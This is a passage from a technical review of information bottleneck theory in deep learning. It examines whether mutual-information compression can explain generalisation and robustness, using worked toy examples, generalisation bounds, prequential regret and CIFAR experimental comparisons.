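The third premise is a mathematical fact, and Amjad and Geiger illustrate its consequences with small invented networks. In one example, the inputs are points in a plane, with the first class on the horizontal axis between 0 and 0.5 and the second on the vertical axis between 0.5 and 1. One network adds the two coordinates and predicts the second class if the sum is above 0.5. Another uses only the vertical coordinate, with a threshold of 0.25. Both have the same value of the bottleneck objective. But if a point from the second class moves down to a height of 0.45, the first network misclassifies it, while the second still classifies it correctly because its boundary leaves room on both sides.

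Another pair of networks gives identical outputs for every input that can occur. They differ only in the empty space between the classes, where the first network's output changes gradually and the second's jumps just beyond the edge of the data. The second network is more fragile, since a small distortion can carry an input over the jump. T is the same random variable in both networks, so no statistic of X, T and Y can distinguish them, whether it is based on information or on distances in T. Amjad and Geiger conclude that one cannot, in general, determine how robust a network is to noisy inputs from its representations alone.

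Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications*, counts the invariance as an advantage as well as a problem. Two architectures may encode the same information in quite different numbers, and a quantity that ignores the choice of numbers can be used to compare them. Alomrani also points out that the counterexamples are synthetic and that nobody had shown they apply to real data. Amjad and Geiger chose simple cases deliberately and expect the same problems in practice. One synthetic case can refute a claim about all networks, but it is poor evidence about what training usually produces.

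### Four inputs on a line

A smaller example, with four equally likely inputs, allows exact comparison. Two inputs are cats (A), two are dogs (B), and T is a single number. Two networks both assign the inputs the values −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. In increasing order of T, the classes are AABB in the first network and ABAB in the second. Swapping −0.9 and 0.9 is a one-to-one map that turns one arrangement into the other.

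In both networks I(X;T) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits and I(T;Y) is 1 bit. The largest margin that a correct classifier can leave around every point is half the distance between the closest cat and dog, which is 0.9 for AABB and 0.1 for ABAB. A threshold at zero separates the classes in AABB, but in ABAB it leaves one cat and one dog on each side, so the thresholded output carries no information about the label.

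Suppose next that somebody adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to T. The compression term becomes

I(X;T+noise) = h(T+noise) − h(noise),

where h is the version of entropy for continuous variables. The first part depends on the four positions and their probabilities, and the second only on σ. Both parts are the same for the two networks, so I(X;T+noise) is equal at every noise level. The order of the labels affects only I(T+noise;Y):

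| σ | I(X;T+noise), both networks, bits | I(T+noise;Y), AABB, bits | I(T+noise;Y), ABAB, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

At σ = 0.1, the left and right pairs are 18 standard deviations apart, so the noisy value practically always reveals which pair the input belongs to, providing 1 bit of information. The two members of a pair are only two standard deviations apart, so the noisy value provides just 0.486 bits about which of them it came from. In the AABB network, the pair determines the label, so the noisy value provides the full 1 bit about the label. In the ABAB network, each pair contains a cat and a dog, so it provides only 0.486 bits about the label.

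Noise therefore removes part of the invariance, and defenders can fairly say that the objection applies to exact mutual information in a noiseless network. Amjad and Geiger accept this, and one of their own remedies is to add noise, either inside the network or only when computing the objective. But in this example the noise makes I(T;Y) sensitive to the margin and leaves the compression term as uninformative as before.

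The noisy compression term does respond to other changes, but it can fall by the same amount whether the representation gets better or much worse. If each pair moves closer together, to −1.01 and −0.99 on the left and 0.99 and 1.01 on the right, I(X;T) stays at 2 bits. With σ = 0.1, I(X;T+noise) falls from 1.49 to 1.01 bits in both networks. The change improves the representation in AABB, where the margin widens from 0.9 to 0.99. In ABAB, the margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, and the information about the label falls from 0.49 bits to 0.01.

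The amount of noise also matters because, as Geiger explains, shrinking all the activations has the same effect on such an estimate as increasing the noise. Amjad and Geiger therefore recommend matching the noise to the scale of T, so that a network cannot appear to compress just by producing smaller numbers. Telling apart the pair of networks that differ only between the classes requires disturbing the input, because no amount of noise in T distinguishes them.

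### Whether the conclusion follows

The examples establish the first half of the conclusion, that networks with equal mutual information can differ in robustness. The second half, "and hence in generalisation", does not follow from Xu and Mannor's theorem, which shows that robustness is sufficient for a small generalisation gap but does not show that it is necessary. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) also points out that a model that generalises well need not come from a robust learning algorithm.

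In one of Amjad and Geiger's examples, the network with the gradual change and the one with the jump make the same prediction on every input that can occur. They have the same training loss and the same expected loss, and so the same generalisation gap, although one is much more fragile. Both networks in the two-dimensional example also classify the undisturbed data correctly. The examples therefore show that two networks can differ in robustness while having the same mutual information and generalising equally well.

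Xu and Mannor do prove that a weaker kind of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation. A learning algorithm is weakly robust if, as the training set grows, its average loss on nearly every possible test set of the same size exceeds its average training loss by at most a negligible amount. This condition is very close to the definition of generalising, which is why the two are equivalent. It involves no distances between examples and no decision boundaries, so it cannot provide the link that the second premise depends on.

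The argument can be repaired without any theorem about robustness. Suppose the classifier on top of T trains only on the two outermost of the four inputs, at −1.1 and 1.1, and puts its threshold halfway between them. It then classifies both unseen inputs correctly in the AABB network and incorrectly in the ABAB network. Training accuracy is 100% in both networks, but accuracy over all four inputs is 100% in AABB and 50% in ABAB, so the generalisation gaps are 0 and 50 points. Since I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are the same in both networks, mutual information does not determine the generalisation gap.

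In the ABAB network, the representation was poorly matched to the classifier. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to this mismatch. Mutual information does not depend on which classifiers will use T, so a tangled representation counts the same as one that a straight line can separate. The paper replaces I(X;T) with a measure of how well a chosen family of classifiers could fit arbitrary labels to examples of the same class. If no classifier in the family can tell such examples apart, none can treat a training cat differently from an unseen one. Across 562 models, this measure correlated strongly with generalisation.

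Part of their theory supports the compression view. If the family of classifiers is unrestricted and the input determines the label, the representations that the original bottleneck prefers are optimal, meaning that any classifier that minimises the training loss also reaches the best achievable test loss. In the example with four inputs, full compression leaves T with one value for cats and one for dogs, so I(X;T) is 1 bit. A classifier that is right about one cat is then right about the other. The damaging rearrangements are possible only while T holds more information than the label requires. The values for cats and dogs may still be very close together, so full compression doesn't guarantee robustness to noise.

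This also shows how mutual information could correlate with the gap without determining it. Among networks that keep the full bit about the label, those with 1 bit of I(X;T) have a gap of zero in this setting, while those with 2 bits can have a gap of 0 or 50 points, depending on the order. In a mix of these networks, the average gap would be smaller at lower I(X;T), even though the invariance holds exactly.

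In *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, training accuracy predicted the generalisation gap well on CIFAR-10 tasks, even though networks with perfect training accuracy had very different gaps depending on whether their labels were natural or random.

The same study found modest correlations between the bound and the gap on noisy images, which count against the stronger objection that mutual information cannot even correlate with robustness. But the study used infinitely wide ensembles, in which T is random even for a fixed input. Like added noise, this randomness sets a scale for distances between outputs, so those distances can affect I(X;T). The correlations are therefore not evidence that exact mutual information tracks robustness in an ordinary deterministic network.

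Amjad and Geiger's other statements are more cautious than the numbered argument. They write that measuring compression by information is insufficient to produce robust representations, but say explicitly that they do not mean it is inadequate. They also say that their examples cast "serious doubts" on using I(X;T), without modification, to make claims about generalisation in deterministic networks. The examples justify that doubt but do not establish the impossibility claim.

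### Constant information during training

A separate argument applies directly to a single training run. If I(X;T) has the same value at every epoch, it cannot track a changing generalisation gap. The argument is valid and needs no premise about robustness.

I(X;T) is often constant throughout training. Amjad and Geiger prove that it is infinite for continuous inputs, many common activation functions and almost all weights. On a finite dataset, a network usually maps each example to a different value of T, so I(X;T) equals the logarithm of the number of examples. For 50,000 images, it stays at 15.6 bits from the first epoch to the last, however the generalisation gap changes. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (2019) describes a result of this kind as refuting the use of the information bottleneck to explain why deterministic networks generalise.

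A network's codes can become more useful for classification while the mutual information between them stays constant. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, using encoders that are one-to-one whatever their weights. They split MNIST images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, encoded each half, and trained the encoders to increase an estimate of the mutual information between the two codes. The true value could not change, because a one-to-one encoder loses no information. The estimate still rose during training, and so did the test accuracy of a linear classifier that identified the digit from the code of the top half.

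They then trained an encoder of the same design to make the linear classifier's task as hard as possible. Accuracy fell well below the roughly 85% that a linear classifier reaches on the raw pixels, and the true mutual information again stayed constant. These results confirm on real images that one-to-one changes to a representation can greatly raise or lower performance. However, they concern test accuracy rather than the generalisation gap, and the mutual information is between two halves of an image.

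Defenders can answer that the argument assumes I(X;T) is constant, which is false for some networks. I(X;T) is finite in the binary networks that Nothnagel and Geiger trained, and it fell during training in most of their experiments. It can also vary in networks with internal noise and, for some weights, in networks with ReLU activations.

The other answer is that information planes show estimates, which can change even when the true value cannot, as in the digit experiment. An estimate of I(X;T) might therefore follow the generalisation gap even in a deterministic network. This would keep the practical proposal viable but weaken the theory somewhat, because if the true information is the same at every epoch, a falling estimate must reflect something else about T, such as how tightly its values cluster.

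## The view that compression must count what was learned

Supporters of the third view agree that discarding input detail helps a network generalise, but they also take into account that the network learns its encoder from the training data. What the encoder discards may depend on memorised training examples, in which case I(X;T) can be low even though the network has overfitted.

### A one-bit encoder that memorises

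*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* gives the extreme example of an encoder that maps every training input to its label and all other inputs arbitrarily. With two equally common classes, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are both 1 bit on the training data. By the criteria of the information bottleneck this encoder is perfect, because it keeps everything about the label and nothing else, but nothing ensures that it labels new inputs correctly.

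In the earlier example of eight photographs, let the cats be numbered 1 to 4, the dogs 5 to 8, and the training set be 1, 4, 5 and 8. An encoder could output 0 for the training cats and the unseen dogs, and 1 for the training dogs and the unseen cats. A classifier that reads 0 as "cat" and 1 as "dog" would then label all four training photographs correctly and the other four incorrectly. Its accuracy would be 100% on the training set and 50% over all eight photographs, so the generalisation gap would be 50 percentage points. I(X;T) would be 1 bit, the same as for the faultless cat–dog encoder.

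With 50,000 training examples and a representation that keeps 1 bit of information about the input, the input compression bound limits the generalisation gap to 0.7 percentage points. But an encoder that memorises the 50,000 training labels and guesses on everything else has a gap of about 50 points.

The example needs an encoder that is free to take any form. Such an encoder can fit every possible labelling of the training set, even with a limit on I(X;T). The example therefore shows that no useful bound based on I(X;T) alone can hold for every learned encoder. However, real networks have less freedom, and the example doesn't show that training ever produces an encoder like this.

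Even for an encoder fixed in advance, the same paper proves a weaker guarantee than the input compression bound. To keep the gap below ε, its theorem requires a number of examples of the order of 2^(6H/ε)/ε², where H is the entropy of T. H is divided by ε in the exponent because of rare values. Suppose one value of T has a probability of 99%, and more than 2⁹⁰ equally likely values share the remaining 1%. The entropy can still be only 1 bit. A classifier that memorises gets every rare training example right and about half of the new rare examples wrong, so its gap stays near 0.5 percentage points for any training set that anyone could collect. With 10 million examples, the input compression bound would put the gap below 0.05 percentage points.

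### Adding the information in the encoder

*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* proves a bound for encoders that training has produced. Leaving out some smaller terms, it has the form

gap ≲ C √((I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder;S)) / n),

where S is the training set, seen as random, and n is its size. The bound holds for every hidden layer, so one can use whichever layer gives the lowest value.

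The first term, I(X;T|Y), is the information that T keeps about the input beyond what the label provides. It equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y). It is 2 bits for the encoder that distinguishes all eight photographs and zero for the cat–dog encoder. I(X;T) itself cannot be zero in a useful classifier, because T must carry information about the label.

The second term, I(encoder;S), is the number of bits of information the trained encoder gives about the training set. Suppose the training set contains two of the four cats and two of the four dogs, with all 36 possible sets equally likely. If a learning method produces the cat–dog encoder every time, the encoder gives no information about which set was used, and the term is zero. The memorising encoder is right about only its four training photographs, so anyone who knows the correct labels can work out the training set from the encoder, and the term is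 log₂ 36, or 5.2 bits.

The proof accounts for the choice of encoder in the same way that the derivation of the input compression bound accounted for the choice of classifier, where selecting one of M classifiers added ln M under the square root. The trained encoder almost always belongs to a set of roughly 2^I(encoder;S) possible encoders, so selecting it adds about I(encoder;S) bits.

Deeper layers usually keep less information about the input, but more of the network then counts as the encoder. At the output layer, the whole network is the encoder, and the first term drops out, leaving only I(S;W), where W is all the weights. This quantity, the information in the weights, is the basis of an older family of bounds that do not involve representations.

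The new bound includes a factor C that depends on the representation, so the bound does not always grow as slowly as the square root of the information. C sums, over the typical values of T within each class, the loss at each value times the square root of that value's probability. If there are two classes, each with 1,024 equally likely values and errors on a tenth of them, C is about 6.4. With two more bits, each class has 4,096 values, and the same error rate makes C about 12.8. In such cases C doubles with every two bits, which matches the exponential growth of the input compression bound. The paper shows that C stays moderate if the losses are concentrated in a few values of T.

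### Comparing training and test representations

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2023), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, consider existing bounds of this type vacuous in most settings. They replace both information terms with a single comparison against a reference distribution, called a prior. Given n training examples and n test examples, the prior assigns a probability to every possible list of their 2n representations. The prior may depend on the data, but it must be symmetric, meaning that a list's probability stays the same if two examples with the same label swap representations. The prior therefore makes no distinction between training and test examples with the same label, such as images of cats.

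Let D be the divergence between the encoder's actual output and the prior. For a deterministic encoder, this is the length of the list in a code based on the prior. With K classes, the average gap over training sets is at most

2 √((2D + K + 2) / n),

with D in natural units, of which one bit is 0.69.

The memorising encoder gives the value 0 to two of the four cats and two of the four dogs, and the value 1 to the rest. There are 36 such arrangements, and a symmetric prior must give them all the same probability, so D is at least 5.2 bits. The cat–dog encoder gives every cat one value and every dog the other, so there is only one arrangement and D can be zero. The encoder that gives each of the eight photographs its own value allows 576 arrangements, so D is at least 9.2 bits. D therefore rises both when T retains unnecessary detail and when the encoder treats training and test examples differently.

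Computing D requires representations of labelled examples from outside the training set, which makes it much less appealing as a substitute for validation. The bound also has a floor, which is 3.1 points with ten classes and 50,000 examples.

For continuous T, D can be infinite. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore replace the real encoder with a coarser one and add any resulting change in the gap to the bound. If the representations form tight clusters, the cluster centres approximate them well, so this version favours geometric compression. On CIFAR-10, a training penalty with an adaptive prior improved performance by about 2.5% over the standard fixed prior. This supports the penalty, but the experiment did not test whether D tracks the gap.

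### Prequential regret

Yang and colleagues take a different route, through data compression in the everyday sense. A sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, the untrained network and the training procedure, including its random seed. Only the sender has the labels, and the task is to transmit them in as few bits as possible. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the training set into consecutive blocks.
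2. Send the labels of the first block with a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per label for K classes.
3. Train the network on all the blocks sent so far. The receiver can do the same and obtains the same network.
4. Use this network to encode the labels of the next block. A label to which it assigned probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the labels have arrived, and add up the bits.
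6. Train a final network on everything, and calculate how many bits the training labels would cost under its predictions.
7. Subtract the second total from the first. The difference is the prequential regret.

The receiver ends up with the final network without being sent its weights. Informally, the extra bits are therefore the bits needed to describe the network.

In an invented example, a network is trained on eight photographs of cats and dogs, split into blocks of two, two and four. After two examples it gives its predicted class 80% probability, and after four examples 90%. These predictions are all correct with natural labels, but only half are correct with coin-flip labels. With either kind of label, the final network gives every training label 99.5% probability.

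| Cost in bits | Natural labels | Coin-flip labels |
|---|---|---|
| First block, uniform code | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Second block | 0.64 | 2.64 |
| Third block | 0.61 | 6.95 |
| Total | 3.25 | 11.59 |
| Final network on all eight | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Regret | 3.19 | 11.53 |

Both final networks fit their labels equally well, but the one that memorised has more than three times the regret. Confident wrong predictions add many bits to the code length. At 90% confidence, a wrong guess adds 3.32 bits, compared with 0.15 for a correct one.

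The method needs no separate validation set, and the final network trains on every label. But every label outside the first block is used once for testing before it is used for training, so the first total in the regret is mostly a sum of losses on examples the network had not yet trained on. Per example, the regret is the average of these losses minus the final training loss, while the generalisation gap in loss is the test loss minus the training loss. The two are calculated so similarly that one would expect them to correlate even if neither had anything to do with compression.

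### What the theorem bounds

Yang and colleagues prove that, under a condition described below, the expected regret is at least

H(W|inputs) − H(W|inputs, labels).

The first term is the average number of bits needed to describe the trained weights to someone who already knows the training inputs. The code is based on how often the training algorithm produces each set of weights as the labels vary. The second term removes the bits due only to random seeds and batch order. If training is deterministic, the second term is zero and the regret bounds the description length directly.

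The condition is that the final network assigns the actual training labels at least as high a probability as an observer who knows how the algorithm behaves would infer from the inputs and the weights. Nobody can check this directly for a deep network, but according to Yang and colleagues, it holds when the network nearly fits its training set and many different labellings would have led to the same weights. It fails when the network underfits or strongly memorises.

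These two requirements are in tension. If a network fits whatever labels it receives, its predictions reveal those labels. The observer is then certain of them, so the final network would also need to assign them probability 1, which it never quite does. When the condition fails, however, the inequality can be off by at most the final network's own code length, which is tiny for a network that fits well.

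A more serious problem is that the bounded quantity, the description length, can be zero. It is the information the weights contain about the labels once the inputs are known, so it cannot exceed the uncertainty about the labels that remains. If every picture of a cat is labelled "cat", that uncertainty is zero, and so is the description length, whether the network generalises or memorises. The 5.2 bits in the memorising encoder, for instance, are all about which photographs were in the training set. The inputs already contain that information, so those bits add nothing to the description length.

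This also weakens the connection that Yang and colleagues draw with I(encoder;S). They show that the total description length of the weights is an upper bound on the encoder term, but the regret covers only the part of that length left once the inputs are known. On image collections such as CIFAR-10, where the picture largely determines the label, this part is small, so the theorem cannot explain why the regret would differ between a good network and a bad one.

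Yang and colleagues derive a limit on the error over a finite test set. Their proof must also count the information needed to specify which examples were in the training set and which were in the test set. With this included, it follows from the formula that the limit never excludes a test error of 100%, even with zero regret. This is because the limit must allow for any event above a certain tiny probability, and the chance that a random split puts all of a very bad model's mistakes into the test set is always above that threshold. The case for regret as a measure of generalisation therefore has to come from experiments.

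### The CIFAR-10 comparison

Yang and colleagues based their main experiment on *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, which trained 540 residual networks, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The networks covered every combination of three depths, three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), three batch sizes, five random training sets of 15,000 images and four random seeds. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks with the same combinations, using up to 40 blocks that grew from 100 images to about an eighth of the data. They took the figures for the competing measures from the earlier paper.

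The table gives correlations with the generalisation gap at the end of training. Only the last row comes from new measurements by Yang and colleagues. The row for training loss is from an appendix of the earlier paper, and Yang and colleagues do not reproduce it.

| Measure | Loss gap, Spearman | Loss gap, Pearson | Error gap, Spearman | Error gap, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), average over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
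| I(X;T), lowest layer | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Information in the weights, I(S;W) | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Sum of both terms of the 2023 bound, lowest layer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Training loss, sign reversed | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Prequential regret | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the networks, whereas Pearson's measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so a measure can have a high rank correlation and a low linear one. For example, a measure might put 100 networks with evenly spaced gaps in perfect order, but be enormous for the last network and nearly equal for the others. Spearman's correlation would be 1 and Pearson's about 0.17. Layer-averaged I(X;T) is a milder case, with a Spearman's correlation of 0.85 and a Pearson's of 0.21. It would often correctly rank two networks by their gaps, but simple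 scaling would not convert its value into a gap. The theory does not predict a straight line anyway, because the bound contains a square root.

The low figure also depends on the estimator. The 2023 paper estimates mutual information in a deterministic network by treating T as if it contained Gaussian noise. With another rule for choosing the amount of noise, the Pearson correlation of layer-averaged I(X;T) rises from 0.21 to 0.71. For the lowest layer it reaches 0.85, slightly higher than the correlation for the combined measure under the same rule. The table therefore shows an advantage from adding the encoder term, but that advantage may depend on how the noise is chosen.

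The numbers behind these correlations are also far from actual mutual information. With 15,000 images, I(X;T) cannot exceed 13.9 bits on the training set, but the estimate at the last hidden layer of the network with the lowest test loss was about 5,700. The paper uses an upper limit that is easier to compute. With Gaussian noise, this limit equals the average squared distance between pairs of representations, divided by twice the noise variance, so it measures how widely the representations are spread. The estimate of the encoder term has the same problem. It compares only five training sets, so the true value is at most 2.3 bits, but the estimates for deep layers are in the millions.

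Training loss is the hardest competing measure to dismiss, because it takes no extra computation and predicted the loss gap about as well as the combined measure. For the error gap, its Pearson correlation was higher, at 0.87 against 0.72, and its Spearman correlation was about the same. The correlation was negative before the table reversed its sign, so networks that fitted their training data better had larger gaps. Training accuracy ranged from 54% to 100%, which is wide enough for this effect to be substantial. The regret and the loss gap both subtract the training loss, so some of the correlation of 0.92 must come from this shared term. Yang and colleagues do not report how well the regret predicts the gap among networks with equal training loss, which would be a much more demanding test.

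The two sets of results are also not fully comparable. Yang and colleagues include only networks with a training accuracy above 85% and attribute this filter to the earlier paper, which applies it to a small experiment on artificial data but doesn't mention it for CIFAR-10. The networks also differ, because each new one started from the weights of the previous one in the sequence of blocks. Yang and colleagues also leave out the earlier paper's best variant, which averages over random seeds and reaches 0.86 and 0.85 with the loss gap. The regret still does better than this variant, most clearly on the error gap.

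Smaller experiments in the 2023 paper give the encoder term mixed support. On FashionMNIST, adding it raised the Spearman correlation from 0.39 to 0.56. In an artificial task with five classes and binned activations, adding it lowered the correlation from 0.33 for I(X;T) alone to about 0.20. When training on that task rewarded compression, the correlation for I(X;T) fell to −0.04. This fits the third view's objection, since a network trained to reduce I(X;T) can do so without generalising better. But the encoder term hardly helped, with a correlation of about 0.03.

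### CIFAR-100 and the underfitted networks

Yang and colleagues also trained 99 networks on all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. They report Pearson correlations of at least 0.9 between the regret and the gap. They give no figures for the competing measures because those estimates did not finish within the 48-hour limit. Most of the networks shared one architecture. Fifty-seven differed from the baseline only in dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and 27 only in weight decay. Both methods limit overfitting, so varying them changes the training loss, the regret and the gap together. The result shows that the regret follows the gap as regularisation changes, but it is weaker evidence about networks that differ in other ways.

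Three networks had negative regret, meaning that the final network encoded the training labels worse than the sequence of earlier networks had. All three were small, were trained with very strong weight decay, and had training accuracy below 25%. A description length cannot be negative, so the theorem does not apply to them, and Yang and colleagues treat them as outliers. Their generalisation gaps were also small, so regret ranked them correctly by gap, even though they were poor classifiers.

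Both experiments compare finished networks, and neither tracks the regret and the gap across the epochs of a single run. Monitoring the regret during training would take a lot of computation because it requires retraining dozens of times.

### Whether the robustness argument applies

Amjad and Geiger objected that one-to-one maps of T can change distances and decision boundaries while mutual information stays the same. In its exact form, the 2023 measure has this weakness too. Such maps leave I(X;T|Y) unchanged because it is the difference between two quantities they do not affect, and they also leave I(encoder;S) unchanged if they are chosen without reference to the training data. In the example with four inputs on a line, the AABB and ABAB networks both have 1 bit of I(X;T|Y), but the classifier built on one had a gap of 0 and the classifier built on the other had a gap of 50 points. This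 does not refute the bound, which only has to be large enough to cover the larger gap.

When noise is added to T, conditioning on the label distinguishes the two networks. At a noise level of 0.1, I(X;T+noise) was 1.49 bits for both. Subtracting the information about the label leaves 0.49 bits for AABB and 1.00 for ABAB, so the better network has the lower value. Replacing I(X;T) with I(X;T|Y) therefore answers part of the objection, provided the noise matches the scale of T.

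Sefidgaran and colleagues' measure behaves similarly. If one may choose the best symmetric prior, applying a one-to-one map to T leaves D unchanged. Distances affect the measure only through the coarser stand-in encoder or a prior with a specific shape, such as a Gaussian.

The objection does not apply to the regret, because the regret depends on predictions and not on the information in T. If the first block contains the outer two of the four inputs and the second contains the inner two, encoding the second block's labels takes far more bits for ABAB, because a classifier trained on the first block gets those labels wrong. The regret does not measure robustness to perturbation, however, because two networks that differ, throughout training, only on inputs that cannot occur have the same regret, however fragile one of them is.

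## Whether robustness goes with generalisation and with compression

The robustness argument assumes that trained networks that generalise better are also more robust, and that their robustness varies independently of I(X;T). Mathematics alone cannot settle either assumption. Amjad and Geiger's invented examples show that robustness can vary while I(X;T) stays the same. But if robustness and compression usually increase together in trained networks, I(X;T) could still be a useful guide to robustness.

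### Robustness and generalisation

The evidence on the first assumption, that robustness goes with generalisation, depends on the kind of robustness. Xu and Mannor's theorem bounds the generalisation gap using the largest difference in loss within any cell. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, one wrong prediction in the same cell as a correct one raises this difference to 1, which makes the bound useless. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* proves that when some inputs could belong to either class, this happens even to the best possible classifier, however the cells are chosen and however much data there is.

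The paper therefore replaces the largest difference with an average over the cells, weighted by each cell's share of the training examples. Suppose 100 cells each hold 1% of the training set, and the loss varies by 1 inside one cell and not at all inside the others. Xu and Mannor's term is then 1, and the new one is 0.01. For many networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, two of the paper's bounds excluded some error rates. The first assumption is now better supported, because a network no longer has to be robust everywhere for the theory to limit its generalisation gap. Like the original theorem, however, the result shows only that robustness is sufficient for a small gap.

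The link between generalisation and robustness to random noise has the best experimental support. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets. With a few exceptions, they kept only networks with 100% training accuracy, so a smaller gap between training and test accuracy also meant higher test accuracy. They measured sensitivity by the norm of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each class probability with respect to each pixel. If the norm is 0.5 and every pixel receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the class probabilities typically move by about 0.05 in total.

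Networks with a lower average norm at the test images generalised better. Random labels and training on the full dataset at once made networks more sensitive, while data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) and ReLU activations made them less sensitive. Underfitting does not seem to be the explanation, because in one set of 2,160 networks with perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10, training loss did not correlate well with generalisation.

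Part of the correlation between low sensitivity and good generalisation may come from confidence. With two classes, the derivative of the predicted probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the underlying score. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a confident network counts as less sensitive even if its scores change just as much. Novak and colleagues found that the norm based on the scores instead of the probabilities predicted test performance less well.

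*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the finding to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Sensitivity predicted their test loss even before training. This is useful for choosing an architecture, but it also means that some of the relationship reflects differences between architectures rather than the effects of training.

### The cost of adversarial robustness

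Adversarial robustness often goes with lower test accuracy. In adversarial training, an attack alters each training image to increase the loss, and the network then learns from the altered image. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, quote earlier results for two networks. Compared with normal training, adversarial training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on ordinary test images from 95.5% to 87.3%, and an ImageNet network's accuracy from 78.81% to 62.32%. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, says that methods that guarantee robustness against a particular attack also reduce test accuracy.

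These figures contradict the first assumption if "generalisation" means test accuracy and "robustness" means resistance to attack. They do not show what happened to the generalisation gap, because adversarial training can reduce accuracy on the ordinary training images as well.

The size of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness depends on the method. Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, raised the ordinary accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 73.4% to 80.6%, while its accuracy under a strong attack stayed at about 44%. But a network can be accurate without being robust, like the one Salvatore and colleagues described in 2026, which had zero robust accuracy.

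A network can also be too stable. Closing the two gaps in a handwritten 3 turns it into an 8. If the perturbation limit allows those strokes, a network whose output never changes within that limit must misread either the 3 or the 8. Zhu, An and Niu (2020), in *Guess First to Enable Better Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, cite Jacobsen and colleagues, who attribute adversarial vulnerability to excessive invariance, meaning that a network ignores changes that ought to alter its answer. Greater stability therefore improves classification only while the changes the network ignores don't affect the correct label.

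### Robustness to changes in the weights

A network can also be robust to small changes in its weights, and this robustness is linked to generalisation through description length. A weight that can vary by 0.1 without affecting the predictions needs about 6.6 fewer bits to describe than one that can vary by only 0.001, and fewer bits in the weights give a smaller upper bound on the generalisation gap.

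In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) found that the weights of a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 tolerated more noise when the adversarial attacks during training were stronger. Since adversarial training usually lowers test accuracy, robustness to weight changes is not a reliable sign of high accuracy. It is not clearly a good guide to the generalisation gap either. In the comparison of 540 CIFAR-10 networks, an estimate of the information in the weights was much worse than layer-averaged I(X;T) at ranking the networks by their gap in loss.

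The first assumption is therefore reasonable for random noise, at least among image classifiers that fit their training data. It is doubtful for adversarial attacks, even though Amjad and Geiger's fragile networks, whose decision boundaries lie very close to the data, are closer to examples of adversarial vulnerability than of average sensitivity to noise.

### Networks trained to compress

The most direct test of the second assumption is to penalise I(X;T) during training and then attack the network. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) made this practical. For each input, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the network draws T from it. Because T is random, I(X;T) is finite. The penalty is the average divergence between these distributions and one fixed Gaussian, which is an upper bound on I(X;T). A stronger penalty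 makes the distributions for different inputs overlap more, so T carries less information about the input.

On MNIST, this reduced the test error from 1.38% to 1.13%. For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues started from the features of a large pretrained network and trained new final layers:

| Final layers | Information kept | Test accuracy, % | Targeted attacks that succeeded, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no noise | Not estimated | 78.75 | 100 |
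| Noisy T, no penalty | Over 10,000 bits | 78.87 | Not given |
| Noisy T, with penalty | About 45 bits | 80.12 | 56.7 |

The attack altered 30 photographs to try to make the network label them "soccer ball". With the compression penalty, 13 of the 30 attempts failed to produce that label, and the average alteration was nearly seven times as large as with the ordinary layers. But the network still misclassified all 30 photographs.

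Some of the robustness did not come from compression. On MNIST, networks with noisy T resisted attacks surprisingly well even when the penalty was almost zero. Alemi and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the classifier formed by combining a Gaussian encoder with the final layer.

The conditional entropy bottleneck instead penalises I(X;T|Y), which excludes the information about the label. Fischer tested it among 60 networks trained on FashionMNIST. Four were ordinary networks, and the other 56 used either the variational or the conditional bottleneck at one of seven strengths. More compressed networks were more robust to both main attacks. A further attack always succeeded against the ordinary network, but only 35.8% of the time against a conditional-bottleneck network that kept about as much information as the label requires, which is 3.3 bits for ten classes. That network's test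 accuracy also stayed high. Compressing further made the network only slightly more robust and much less accurate, because it could no longer distinguish all ten classes.

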